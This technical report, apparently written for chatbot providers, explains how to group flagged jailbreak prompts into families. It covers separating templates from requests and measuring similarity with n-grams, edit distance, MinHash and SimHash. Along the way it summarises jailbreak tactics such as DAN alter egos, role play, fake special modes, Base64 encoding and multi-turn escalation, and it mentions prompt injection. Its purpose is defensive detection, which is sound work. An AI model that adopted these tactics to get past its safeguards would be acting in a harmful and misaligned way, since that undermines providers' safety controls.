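# Grouping Flagged Chatbot Prompts into Jailbreak Families

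## What a jailbreak family is and why flagged prompts are grouped

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot give an answer its safety rules forbid. Companies train their chatbots to decline some requests. ChatGPT, for example, refused to explain how to pick a lock (Fortune, 2023). A jailbreak surrounds such a request with extra text, often a story or a role for the chatbot to play, and the chatbot may then answer it. Many users copy this text from a forum or prompt-sharing site, paste in their own request, perhaps change a name or a sentence, and pass it on. Some buy it. The security company Group-IB counted 251 posts asking for or selling jailbreaks on dark-web forums by the end of September 2025, almost twice its count for all of 2024, and found one seller offering reusable texts by subscription.

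Many of the suspicious prompts that reach a chatbot provider are near-copies of one another. Providers sort them into families, which are sets of jailbreaks that share an origin or a method, to find out how many different attacks they face and which are new.

### Template, payload and flagged traffic

Most jailbreaks consist of a payload, which is the particular forbidden request, and a template, which is everything else and which other users can reuse with their own requests. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a study of how jailbreaks change from month to month, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write a malicious prompt as an exploit *e* followed by a payload *p*. Their exploit is what this report calls the template. On JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them in 2023, the typical entry had a placeholder where the visitor should type a request.

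A jailbreak prompt delivers a harmful request, the payload, using a method, the template. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a study of detectors for harmful requests, relies on this split. It puts both requests in a pair into byte-identical templates, so the two prompts differ only in what the user asks for. The split is less clean for four of the study's templates, which are encodings. These rewrite the request itself, so removing the template does not reveal the plain request.

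In this report, a universal jailbreak is a template that works with many different payloads. Other definitions vary. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has used a similar one, "consistent attack strategies that work across many queries". In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, compares universal jailbreaks to a recipe that keeps producing harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges real misuse would need. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) uses the term only for four prompts that worked across different models as well as different requests. The opposite is a jailbreak built around one request. When Piet and colleagues cleaned a public collection of 2,674 supposed jailbreaks, they removed 1,036 from a single site because the entries were long role-play stories, written to draw out explicit content, that could not carry any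 other request.

Flagged traffic is the set of conversations that a filter, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or a person has marked as possible misuse. In Anthropic's current design, a check that uses very little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Flagged conversations are not necessarily malicious. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set the classifiers on one of its models to trigger on requests it knows are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Piet and colleagues generated answers to ordinary user prompts, ran the answers through an automatic toxicity filter and read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers the filter caught. They found 54 jailbreaks, fewer than one in twenty. The share in a provider's own flagged traffic could be very different, because they filtered answers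 and expected their collection to be mostly benign. Still, anyone grouping jailbreaks has to expect a lot of other material in flagged traffic.

### What a provider gains from grouping

The most obvious benefit of grouping flagged prompts is that analysts have less to read. Piet and colleagues simulated ten months of jailbreak use by drawing ten prompts a day from JailbreakChat, weighted by the site's votes, and giving each prompt its own payload. The resulting 3,000 messages were all different, so a search for exact copies would find none, but they came from only 76 templates. An analyst with the messages sorted by template could read 76 texts, about one for every forty messages. This ratio follows from the simulation's design, and real traffic may be more or less repetitive.

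Grouping also helps a provider interpret the number of flagged messages. A thousand in a day may come from a thousand people pasting one popular template, which calls for one fix, or from several dozen separately invented techniques. Grouping helps with judging severity too. The draft scale that Anthropic published for grading jailbreaks scores, among other things, how many distinct tasks a technique works on and how easily an attacker can obtain it. If hundreds of unconnected accounts send the same template with hundreds of different requests, the provider has some evidence on both points that it could not get from any single message.

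Grouping flagged prompts can also help a provider notice new jailbreak techniques. When Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data and did not update it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts reversed most of the decline, because templates mostly change slowly, but they expect this to work poorly against an entirely new technique. Noticing a new technique early is useful because a few examples can improve defences considerably. *Rapid Response* (2024) used a language model to generate many variants of each observed jailbreak strategy and adapted defences to the results. More variants generally gave better protection. A provider can do this only after someone has noticed that the few examples belong together and are unfamiliar.

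### Three senses of "family"

People who study jailbreaks use "family" for at least three different things.

In the first sense, a family is a set of variants, or edited copies, of a known template. Many variants are near-duplicates, which differ from one another only by small changes. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) group prompts this way in *Do Anything Now*. For 1,405 jailbreaks shared online, they counted the character edits separating each pair, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and called the resulting groups "communities".

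In the second sense, a family is a set of prompts that all descend from the same original, however much they have changed. Their lineage is the order in which they descended. Heavy overlap in text is good evidence of copying, because two four-hundred-word prompts hardly ever match almost throughout by chance. Little overlap doesn't show that two prompts are unrelated, since someone may have rewritten the original from top to bottom.

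In the third sense, a family is a set of jailbreaks that use the same tactic, whatever their wording. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts attacks from a red-teaming challenge, where participants deliberately try to break a model, into seven "jailbreak families" of this kind. One of them, impersonation and fictional scenarios, covered 696 dialogues, 51.0% of the total. Dialogues in such a family need not share a text or an ancestor.

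In practice, a family of prompts with similar text can combine several techniques. Shen and colleagues describe one such family, a community they named "Advanced", that combines four tactics, including false claims about the chatbot's history and a pretence that the user has switched on a special mode with extra privileges. *SoK* (2026) finds the same mixing in prompt injection, a related attack that plants instructions in material an AI system reads. It clustered several thousand injection templates and compared the clusters with labels for technique. In the largest cluster, of 968 templates, 82% used one class of technique, 48% another and 34% a third. A further class appeared in at least 94% of the templates in every cluster, so its label could not distinguish the clusters.

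Malware analysts have the same problem. *DEFEAT* (2026), a system for catching ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money), groups samples by how they read and write files. On average, each behaviour cluster held samples from about seven named families, and individual families also operated in many distinct ways. Both the names and the clusters are valid, but they serve different purposes, so a report of "a new family" is unclear until the reader knows which grouping the analyst meant.

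### DAN

The best-known family is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The user tells ChatGPT to act as an alter ego that isn't bound by the usual rules, and the prompt repeats this many times. According to a press story in the AI Incident Database, it began with a Reddit post by a 22-year-old college student in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. Many copies and edited versions followed. *Don't Listen To Me* observes that many DAN-type variants differ only in the name of the fictional model and perform about equally well, which makes them near-duplicates in the strictest sense. But "dan" is among the top ten keywords of four of the eleven large communities that Shen and colleagues list, and "betterdan" is among those of a fifth. The name therefore covers several text families that share a tactic and probably a common origin. DAN-style prompts no longer worked when Future AGI, a software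 vendor, tried them on GPT-5.5 in July and August 2026.

DAN's origin also shows that several people can invent the same tactic. The student told Business Insider that he got the idea while scrolling through a ChatGPT forum where many users were already making "evil" versions of the chatbot. By his account, he borrowed the idea but wrote his own text. Whether DAN descends from those earlier prompts depends on whether borrowing an idea counts as descent. For grouping prompts, it is more useful not to count it, because a borrowed idea leaves no trace in the text that anyone could check. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected several methods that users had found by the end of the chatbot's first day, too early for any of those users to have copied DAN.

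### Six sample prompts

Six invented prompts illustrate the differences. The requests and templates are harmless, and the templates only imitate the form of a jailbreak. Request X is a question about boiling an egg, and request Y is one about planets.

| Prompt | Text | History |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | You are Captain Marmalade, a ship's cook who answers every question. Captain, how do I boil an egg? | The original template, with X |
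| P2 | You are Captain Marmalade, a ship's cook who answers every question. Captain, which planets have rings? | Another user copies P1's template exactly, with Y |
| P3 | You are Captain Pickle, an old ship's cook who answers every question. Captain, how do I boil an egg? | Another user changes the name in P1 and adds a word, with X |
| P4 | Pretend to be the sailor in charge of a galley, someone with a reply for anything. Sailor, how do I boil an egg? | Another user rewrites P1's template completely, with X |
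| P5 | Let's put on a play. Your part is Professor Teapot, a wizard with no secrets. First line: how do I boil an egg? | Someone who has never seen P1 writes a different template, with X |
| P6 | The caterer has quit, my sister marries on Sunday and forty guests expect eggs for breakfast, so how long should the pan stay on the heat? | A one-off with no reusable template |

A one-off is a jailbreak written for a single request or user, with no near-duplicates in the traffic. In P6 the request is part of the story, so there is no slot where a question about planets would fit. Each sense of "family" puts a different set of prompts in P1's family.

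| Sense of family | In the same family as P1 | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Same text with edits | P2, P3 | P4, P5, P6 |
| Same descent | P2, P3, P4 | P5, P6 |
| Same tactic (role play) | P2, P3, P4, P5 | P6 |

P4 and P5 are hard to tell apart from the six texts alone. Both ask for role play, neither shares any wording with P1 beyond the request, and a reader can't tell that the writer of P4 was working from P1 and the writer of P5 was not. A system that reports P4 as new makes a false split, mistaking a variant of a known family for a new one. A system that files P5 under Captain Marmalade makes a false merge, absorbing a new family into a known one. Calling these errors assumes that family means descent. Under the tactic sense, putting P5 with P1 is correct, and under the text sense, P4 is a new family. Error rates for a grouping method therefore mean little unless the reader knows which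 sense of family was used.

In the table, P1, P3, P4 and P5 all end with the same question, while P2, whose template is an exact copy of P1's, ends with a different one. In prompts this short, the question is a large part of the text, so a careless comparison of whole messages would count a shared question as evidence that prompts belong to the same family.

### From flagged prompts to families

The work of grouping runs through five steps.

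1. **Separate the template from the payload.** With the requests cut away, P1 and P2 become identical and the egg stops linking P5 to P1. P6 has nothing to cut.
2. **Measure similarity.** A comparison of wording is enough to tie P3 to P1. P4 needs a comparison of meaning, which may pull in P5 as well.
3. **Form groups.** A similarity score concerns two prompts at a time. Turning scores into families takes a threshold, the similarity above which two prompts count as related, and a rule for what happens when A resembles B and B resembles C but A does not resemble C.
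4. **Order the groups in time.** Dates suggest a lineage: if P3 first appears a week after P1, it is more likely the copy than the source. They only suggest it, because the first copy a provider receives need not be the first one written.
5. **Decide what is new.** Each group, and each prompt that fits no group, is either a variant of something known or a new arrival. P2 and P3 are easy. For P4 and P5 the right answers are opposite, and the texts alone may not be enough to tell which is which.

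## Separating the template from the request it carries

Grouping starts by cutting the request out of each prompt, because comparing whole messages measures both how alike the templates are and how alike the requests are. Jaccard similarity, applied to words, is the number of distinct words two prompts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Among the six sample prompts, P1 and P2 share the 11 words of the Captain Marmalade template out of 21 in total, so they score only 0.52 despite using exactly the same template. P1 and P5, whose writers worked independently, score 0.22 because they share 7 words out of 32, six of which are the question about the egg.

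Without the questions, P1 and P2 score 1.00. P1 and P5 score 0.04, because the only word they still share is "a". Removing the questions does not help with P4, the complete rewrite of P1. P4 scores 0.23 against P1 with the question and 0.04 without it, almost the same as P5 in both cases.

### The effect of length

Suppose each template has T distinct words, each request has Q, and no word appears in more than one template or request. Two prompts with the same template and different requests then share T of their T + 2Q distinct words, while two prompts with different templates and the same request share Q of 2T + Q. Both scores depend only on the ratio of T to Q.

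| Template length : request length | Same template, different requests | Different templates, same request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 : 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 5 : 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 : 5 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

A 400-word role play with a 20-word question is in the top row, where the cut hardly changes the result. The harder cases are short templates with long requests, such as a one-sentence pretext in front of a pasted article. At a threshold of 0.5, two prompts that share a template are linked only if the template is more than twice as long as the request. If the request is more than twice as long as the template, prompts are grouped by request instead. At a threshold of 0.8, the template must be more than eight times as long as the request. Actual scores are a little higher than these because real texts share common words like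 "a" and "the".

Methods that compare meaning use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers. No simple formula covers these methods, but they carry the same risk. *SoK* clustered a prompt-injection collection that includes a benchmark with 400 requests, each placed in five different templates. Embeddings could group those five prompts by their shared request, so *SoK* removed the request from every template before embedding it.

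### Cleaning the text

**Normalising.** Two copies of a prompt can look identical but contain different characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate codes for many characters that look alike, and some characters have no width. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026), an audit of four databases of biomedical abstracts, found that the same paper retrieved from two of them arrives as different bytes. Unless someone normalises the text first, the two copies get different embeddings and different hashes (short fingerprints that are equal for identical texts).

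*CORTEX* (2026), a method for organising web text, cleans text in a typical way. It applies the Unicode rule NFKC, which replaces variants such as full-width letters with the standard ones. It then collapses runs of spaces and line breaks, removes zero-width and control characters, and trims both ends of the text. For jailbreaks it makes sense to ignore case as well. NFKC does not convert the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a", so prompts with swapped letters need a separate table of look-alikes.

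Cleaning can also destroy information. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that the preparation of its training text at first collapsed every run of four or more spaces, removing the indentation that Python programs depend on. Of 500 sampled Python files, 106 could be parsed, compared with 452 after a rebuild that kept the spaces. Lowercasing corrupts Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, because Base64 treats "a" and "A" as different symbols. The safest course is to keep the original message and normalise a copy used only for comparison.

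*SoK* removed exact copies by matching records byte for byte, without normalizing whitespace, and still discarded 423,876 of 868,374 records (48.8%). Most of these copies came from two sources, so the figure doesn't indicate how much duplication a provider would find in its own traffic. A provider has reason to record how many copies of a prompt it received, when they were sent and from which accounts, since this shows how far the prompt has spread.

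Hashing matches only identical texts. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful instruction files for AI agents, describes two files with the same workflow and section order, one with an extra block of prerequisites. Their hashes differ even after normalisation, but in a blind review the pair was judged with high confidence to share a template.

Some users write the request, or the whole prompt, in Base64 or a simple cipher. Two prompts that wrap different requests in the same cipher may look unrelated until someone decodes them. *SoK*'s annotators decode any hidden text before they apply their other tests. Decoding matters more for prompts from live attackers than for published collections. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of those sampled from a competition where people attacked a defended assistant. Obfuscation here also includes rewording and splitting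 a request into pieces, which no decoder can reverse mechanically. Recording that a prompt was encoded is useful because the encoding is part of the template. A decoder should discard any result that isn't readable text, since ordinary strings can happen to be valid Base64.

Grouping conversations requires choosing which messages to compare. The chatbot's replies are a poor choice because they vary from one attempt to the next and the user didn't write them. Comparing only the flagged message is also risky. If a user pastes the template first and asks the question in the next message, the flagged message may contain only the question.

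Users may often send the template and the request in separate messages. Among the 2,674 supposed jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues cleaned, 866 were universal jailbreaks with no request in them, and only 72 came with one. "If you have understood" was a frequent phrase near the end of such prompts, which suggests that many are written to get a reply before the user sends the request. Comparing each user message separately, and also all of them joined together, covers both prompts that include the request and prompts that leave it for a later message.

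The last step replaces the request with a fixed placeholder. This is better than deleting the request because it preserves the request's position, and an analyst can later test the template by inserting other requests. But the placeholder replaces only the request itself. In the benchmark with 400 requests, *SoK* found that names of software tools remained in the templates, and each name matched exactly one request. The paper's ranking of encoders was the same without that benchmark.

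### Extraction by a language model

Jailbreak templates posted on forums often already have a placeholder where the request goes. In flagged traffic, somebody has to find where the request begins and ends, and Piet and colleagues gave this job to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. They used a few-shot prompt, with three examples of jailbreaks already separated into the template and the payload, which is the request. The prompt defines both terms and includes an instruction to analyse the jailbreak without answering it. The model must return the template with a placeholder and, separately, a word-for-word copy of the payload. If the whole jailbreak is a general-purpose template, the model should report that there is no payload.

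Asking the model for both the template and the payload is useful because one may be usable when the other is wrong. If the model garbles the template but copies the payload correctly, a program can find the payload in the original message and cut it out, leaving the template. If the payload is incomplete, the template may still be good. The two outputs can also be checked together, since putting the payload back into the template should reproduce the original message. Cutting from the original also helps with grouping, because a language model asked to repeat a long text may correct a spelling or smooth a sentence, erasing small differences that a comparison of wording relies on.

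In their test, the smaller model correctly separated the template from the request in 95% of prompts. The larger GPT-4o reached 98%, but they chose the smaller model for speed and cost. The failures were refusals and cases where the model missed part of the payload. They built the test prompts by joining jailbreaks from one public collection to harmful requests from another, so every prompt had a clean boundary. Flagged traffic includes prompts without one, so accuracy there is probably below 95%.

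Separation was harder when the attack text made no sense to a reader. Piet and colleagues tested their full system, which extracts a template and tries it with other requests, on two kinds of machine-generated attack. It caught 79% of the successful prompts of one kind and 51% of the other, and they attribute the misses to the separation step. The extractor also returns a "template" for harmless messages. When one user asked a chatbot to shorten a sentence about a beach bum, the extractor returned the instruction plus the first four letters of "Professional". Flagged traffic contains many harmless messages, so some of the resulting families will be groups of ordinary requests, such as requests for a summary.

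### What a 5% error rate does to grouping

The simulated traffic of Piet and colleagues contains 3,000 messages from 76 templates, so a 5% error rate would spoil about 150 messages. In the worst case, each spoiled message matches nothing and forms its own group, and the analyst sees 226 groups, about two-thirds of which are mistakes. That would be a serious problem for anyone looking for new jailbreaks, because a new jailbreak also starts as a group with one member.

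The usual damage is probably much smaller. A message with a T-word template and a Q-word request still attached shares T of its T + Q words with the clean template. For the 400-word role play with the 20-word question, that gives 0.95, and almost any threshold would still put the message in the right family. For a template no longer than its request, it gives 0.5 or less. The errors therefore fall mostly on short templates, where separation matters most. They may also fall unevenly across requests, because a model is more likely to refuse to process the most alarming ones. A provider should therefore count refusals separately and have a person review them.

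### Extraction by comparing copies

Another way to find the payload is to line up several prompts that share a long passage and remove whatever differs. P1 and P2 agree up to the last "Captain" and then diverge, so the ending must be the request. This method needs no language model, so there is no risk of a refusal. Piet and colleagues searched for shared passages in a simple way when they merged two collections. They compared the first 150 characters of each prompt with the 76 known templates and treated a match as the same jailbreak. They were checking dates rather than removing payloads, but the same test could find prompts to line up.

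The method needs at least two copies of a template with different requests. If everyone who uses a template asks the same thing, the request looks like part of the template. Edits to the template also look like requests. When P3 is added to the comparison, the captain's name differs too ("Marmalade" and "Pickle") and becomes a second slot. Comparing the opening characters fails if a user puts a greeting in front. The method is also somewhat circular, because an analyst needs rough groups to separate template from request, and then uses the separation to improve the groups.

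*RePD* (2024), a defence against jailbreaks, combines the two approaches. It searches a database for the known template most similar to the incoming prompt, fills that template with a random question, and shows the model how to separate the two before the model handles the real prompt. Piet and colleagues suggest that similar techniques might improve their own separation step. *RePD* should work best on variants of known templates, since the example may not help much when a new template has no close match in the database.

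### A test set with only one request

Requests can also distort the data that researchers use to test grouping. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. One of its twelve attack sets, SAA, adds a meaningless string to the end of each prompt. The SAA prompts all shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string. To check whether the detectors' results held for other requests, the researchers rebuilt the set as SAA-850, which combines the released template and strings with 850 distinct requests from two public lists.

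The change made little difference for the main detector in the study. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary users' prompts, the detector caught 11.4% of the original set and 11.2% of the rebuilt one on Llama-2, an open model from Meta. On Mistral, another open model, it caught nearly all of both sets.

A clustering test would be much more sensitive to the change. The prompts in the original set all share one template and one request, so sorting by either puts them in one group and gets full marks. If the other attack sets in the test also reuse one request each, a method that ignores templates could score perfectly. On SAA-850, that method would produce up to 850 groups and fail.

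Giving each jailbreak a different request solves only half of the problem. Piet and colleagues did this for nearly every jailbreak to keep detectors from memorising common phrases. As a result, their data contain almost no pairs like P1 and P5 and can't show whether a method would wrongly merge them. A fair test needs several templates crossed with several requests, as in the benchmark in *SoK*, which has five templates for each of 400 requests.

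### Prompts that do not come apart

One-offs such as P6 have no template to recover, and neither do short messages where the pretext and the request share a sentence. *SoK* gives the example of someone who claims to be the reader's boss and to need a password to keep operations running. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of instructions planted in online material, found that the target of an attack was often inseparable from its purpose, and labelled the two together.

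Long stories are harder to recognise as inseparable from their requests, because a language model asked to extract a template will usually find something to remove. In a fan-fiction scene about the cartoon character Naruto, the extractor built by Piet and colleagues replaced a short tag in brackets and left the rest of the scene in the "template". Testing such a template with new requests can expose the mistake. Piet and colleagues found that when a prompt was long or written for a single purpose, the model often ignored the new request and answered the original one.

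In an attack spread over several turns, a user may begin with innocent questions and move a little further with each message, so that no single message contains the forbidden request. Joining the messages captures the whole attack but doesn't create a boundary between template and request. Piet and colleagues left such attacks out of their study, partly because single-message attacks already work and take less effort. *SoK* labels each turn separately, which describes the methods used but does not recover the request.

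When a prompt has no separable request, the most useful result is a note of that, so that later steps can compare the whole prompt or leave it for a person. The instructions Piet and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini specify an answer for a template without a payload, but not for a payload without a template.

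## Matching prompts by shared wording

After removing the requests, the next step is to score how similar each pair of templates is. Counting shared text takes the least compute.

### N-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. Broder called such a run a shingle in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, a 1997 paper on finding near-copies among web pages, and many later papers use his term. To compare two texts, a program lists the distinct n-grams in each and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two lists. The earlier scores for the sample prompts used single words (n = 1). Longer n-grams also capture word order, so two texts that use the same words in different sentences no longer score as similar.

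Lowercasing P1 and removing its punctuation and request leaves the template "you are captain marmalade a ship's cook who answers every question captain". Its 12 words make 10 trigrams (sequences of three consecutive words), from "you are captain" to "every question captain". P2's template has the same 10 trigrams, so the pair scores 1.00.

P3's template has 11 trigrams and shares six of them with P1: "you are captain", "ship's cook who", "cook who answers", "who answers every", "answers every question" and "every question captain". Together the two templates have 15 different trigrams, so the score is 6/15, or 0.40. P4, the complete rewrite, shares no trigram with P1 and scores 0.

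The result depends heavily on the choice of n-gram.

| N-grams compared, requests removed | P1 and P2 | P1 and P3 | P1 and P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 3 words | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 8 words | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 characters, spaces included | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

P3 shares no eight-word n-grams with P1 because their longest unbroken match is seven words long. More generally, Broder notes that changing one word alters every word n-gram that contains it, up to n of them. Character n-grams are less sensitive to this because a changed word alters only those that include its letters.

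With the requests left in, P1 scores 0.50 against P2 and 0.57 against P3 on trigrams, so the edited copy looks closer to P1 than the exact copy does.

Broder defines a second measure, containment, which helps when a prompt still includes the request. The containment of A in B is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number in A. All 10 trigrams of P1's template occur in the full text of P2, so the template's containment in P2 is 1.00, while the Jaccard similarity is 10/14, or 0.71. A provider with a clean copy of a template can use containment to find it inside longer messages, including those from which a language model failed to extract it.

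### Edit distance

The edit distance between two texts, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Twenty edits mean little in a long prompt and a great deal in a short one, so the usual score divides by length:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

Here d is the edit distance. Turning P1's template into P3's takes 12 edits, seven to change "marmalade" into "pickle" and five to change "a" into "an old". The longer template has 76 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 12/76, or 0.84. The same pair scored 0.40 on trigrams, so the two measures need separate thresholds. Shen and colleagues grouped 1,405 jailbreaks by edit distance, using a threshold of 0.5.

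Edit distance works well for small changes scattered through a text but badly for moved passages. If a user moves the last paragraph of a template to the top, edit distance counts the move as deleting the paragraph and typing it again. Nearly all the trigrams stay the same, because only those at the joins change. According to the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items*, an advantage of n-grams is that texts sharing sentences have many n-grams in common even when the sentences come in a different order.

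The standard way of computing edit distance is slow because it fills in a table with one cell for every pair of characters, one from each text. Comparing two prompts of 2,000 characters each takes four million cells.

### The number of pairs

A collection of N prompts contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the 1,405 jailbreaks of Shen and colleagues make 986,310 pairs. At four million cells per pair, comparing them all takes about 4 × 10^12 steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in a few hours. A million prompts make about 5 × 10^11 pairs, and the same method would take about sixty years at a billion steps a second.

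Search engines faced this problem in the 1990s. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues estimated that grouping 30 million web pages by comparing every pair would take about 10^15 comparisons. Techniques from such work reduce the computation each comparison needs and skip most of the pairs.

### MinHash

MinHash replaces a text's list of n-grams with a short, fixed-length summary from which a program can estimate Jaccard similarity. It takes five steps.

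1. List the distinct n-grams of the template, for example its word trigrams.
2. Put each one through a hash function whose output is a number that looks random.
3. Keep only the smallest number. This is the template's minimum hash.
4. Repeat with other hash functions, say 100 in all. The 100 minimum hashes are the template's signature.
5. To compare two templates, count the positions where their signatures agree. The share of positions that agree estimates the Jaccard similarity.

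The estimate works because, for any one hash function, the chance that two minimum hashes agree equals the Jaccard similarity. P1 and P3 have 15 different trigrams between them, six of which they share. The hash function in effect shuffles the 15 into a random order, so each is equally likely to come first. If one of the six shared trigrams comes first, it has the smallest number in both templates and the minimum hashes agree. If one of the other nine comes first, it is the minimum for only the template that contains it, so the minimum hashes differ. They therefore agree with probability 6/15, which is the Jaccard similarity of 0.40. Broder proves this for any two sets. The argument ignores the rare case in which two different trigrams get the same number.

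The method needs many hash functions because each one shows only whether two prompts match or not. *Finding Similar Items II* (Schönhuth, 2023) uses the share of functions that match to estimate the probability of a match. With 100 functions, P1 and P3 would usually match on 30 to 50 of them. Broder considered 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough. His own version shuffles once and keeps the smallest 100 or so numbers, instead of the single smallest from each of 100 shuffles. It takes 300 to 800 bytes per document.

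Signatures save a lot of storage for web pages but often not for flagged prompts. The template of P1, for example, is shorter than its signature would be. Signatures also make it possible to skip comparing most pairs, which matters more for prompts than the storage does.

### Locality-sensitive hashing

A locality-sensitive hash function tends to give similar texts the same value, while an ordinary one scatters them at random. Charikar's 2002 paper *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* defines locality-sensitive hashing as a scheme in which the probability that two items get the same hash equals their similarity. MinHash meets this definition for Jaccard similarity.

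To search for similar prompts, a program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers. For each band, it puts prompts with identical numbers into the same bucket. It then compares two prompts only if they share a bucket in at least one band.

Suppose two prompts have Jaccard similarity s. They agree in any one position with probability s, and in all r positions of a band with probability s^r. They fail to match in that band with probability 1 − s^r, and in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. So the probability that the program compares them is

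1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 100 hash functions in 20 bands of five, the formula gives these values.

| Similarity s | Probability of comparison (b = 20, r = 5) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 |

The program almost never compares two prompts that score 0.2 and almost always compares two that score 0.8. If unrelated prompts typically scored 0.05, it would compare about 3 million of the 5 × 10^11 pairs in a collection of a million prompts. A needless comparison wastes only a little time, because the program computes the real score and rejects the pair. Missing a similar pair is worse, because no later step checks it. Leskovec (2024), in slides for a Stanford course on data mining, lists such misses as the method's downside.

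P1 and P3 have a trigram similarity of 0.40, so these settings would miss the pair about four times in five, although one is plainly a copy of the other. Fifty bands of two would catch it more than 99.9% of the time, but would also compare about 12% of pairs with a similarity of 0.05. If all the pairs among a million prompts had that similarity, this would mean about 59 billion comparisons.

Extra identical copies of a known template don't make a new variant easier to catch. If ten users have pasted a template unchanged, all ten copies have the same signature, so a variant that scores 0.5 against the template matches all of them or none. Copies with small differences are more useful because each gives the variant another chance to match.

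### SimHash

Charikar also devised SimHash, which reduces a whole text to a short fingerprint. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) describes how to compute a 64-bit version. The program starts with 64 counters at zero and hashes each feature of the text, such as a word or n-gram, to 64 bits. Where a bit is 1, the program adds the feature's weight to the matching counter, and where it is 0, it subtracts the weight. At the end, each positive counter becomes a 1 in the fingerprint and each negative one a 0. Two texts with mostly the same features push most counters the same way, so their fingerprints differ in only a few bits.

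Manku and colleagues tested 64-bit fingerprints on 8 billion web pages and found it reasonable to treat two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most three bits. Each fingerprint takes 8 bytes, compared with 24 for an earlier method based on shingles. The three-bit limit also makes searching fast. If a program divides each fingerprint into four blocks, three differing bits can affect at most three of them, so at least one block must match exactly. The program can therefore find possible near-duplicates by looking up each block.

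The limit suits web pages that differ only in an advertisement or a date, but it is strict for jailbreaks. The chance that a bit differs is proportional to the angle between the two texts' lists of features, treated as vectors. For the trigrams of P1 and P3, that angle is about 55 degrees, so their fingerprints should differ in around 20 bits. Raising the limit to 20 would also match roughly one unrelated pair in 500, or about a billion pairs among a million prompts. SimHash is therefore best at finding pasted copies with tiny changes.

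### Choosing a length and a threshold

*Finding Similar Items* recommends n-grams long enough that any given one is unlikely to appear in any given document. Its rule of thumb is to treat English as having only 20 characters, which gives 20^n possible n-grams. Five-character n-grams then have 3.2 million possibilities, which is plenty for an email, and the chapter considers nine characters safe for long documents such as research articles. Flagged prompts range from the length of an email to that of a research article.

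Longer n-grams match by accident less often, but each edit changes more of them. In a template with N distinct n-grams, replacing k words that are at least n positions apart destroys nk n-grams and creates nk new ones, so the Jaccard similarity becomes (N − nk)/(N + nk). For a 400-word template with 20 words changed, the similarity is 0.74 with trigrams and 0.42 with eight-word n-grams. A user can make 20 changes with one search-and-replace by renaming a character mentioned 20 times, and *Don't Listen To Me* found that many DAN-type prompts differ only in such a name.

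Two safety studies from autumn 2026 used n-grams to look for repeated material, with quite different rules. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether separately trained copies of a model fail on the same prompts. Their safety training data included jailbreaks collected from the internet, so some of their test prompts might already have been in it. They dropped a prompt when more than half its tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) fell in 8-grams shared with a single user message in the training data. They searched separately for exact matches to cover prompts too short to contain an 8-gram.

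These two checks removed 194 of the 6,532 test prompts. The researchers then removed every remaining prompt that shared a human-written jailbreak template with a failed prompt, which eliminated another 46. In all, they removed 18 of the 114 templates. Some of the 46 may have passed the checks because a longer request added tokens that matched nothing, which put them below the one-half mark.

Chang and colleagues' rule is closer to containment than to Jaccard similarity, because it measures how much of the prompt the training message covers. It is therefore much more tolerant of scattered edits. In a 400-word template with 20 evenly spaced changes, every unchanged word still belongs to an unbroken run of eight unchanged words, so coverage is 95%, whereas the Jaccard similarity was 0.42. But if every eighth word changes, no such run remains and coverage falls to zero, while the trigram similarity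 is still 0.45.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for repeated test questions in *FUSE*, their framework for measuring dangerous capabilities. They lowercased 200 chemistry and biology questions, stripped the whitespace, and compared them by Jaccard similarity over 8-character n-grams. Of the 19,900 pairs, 155 had a similarity of at least 0.50. At a threshold of 0.80, 38 questions were redundant, leaving 162 that counted as separate. No two questions were identical after cleaning, so a search for exact copies would have found none of the 38.

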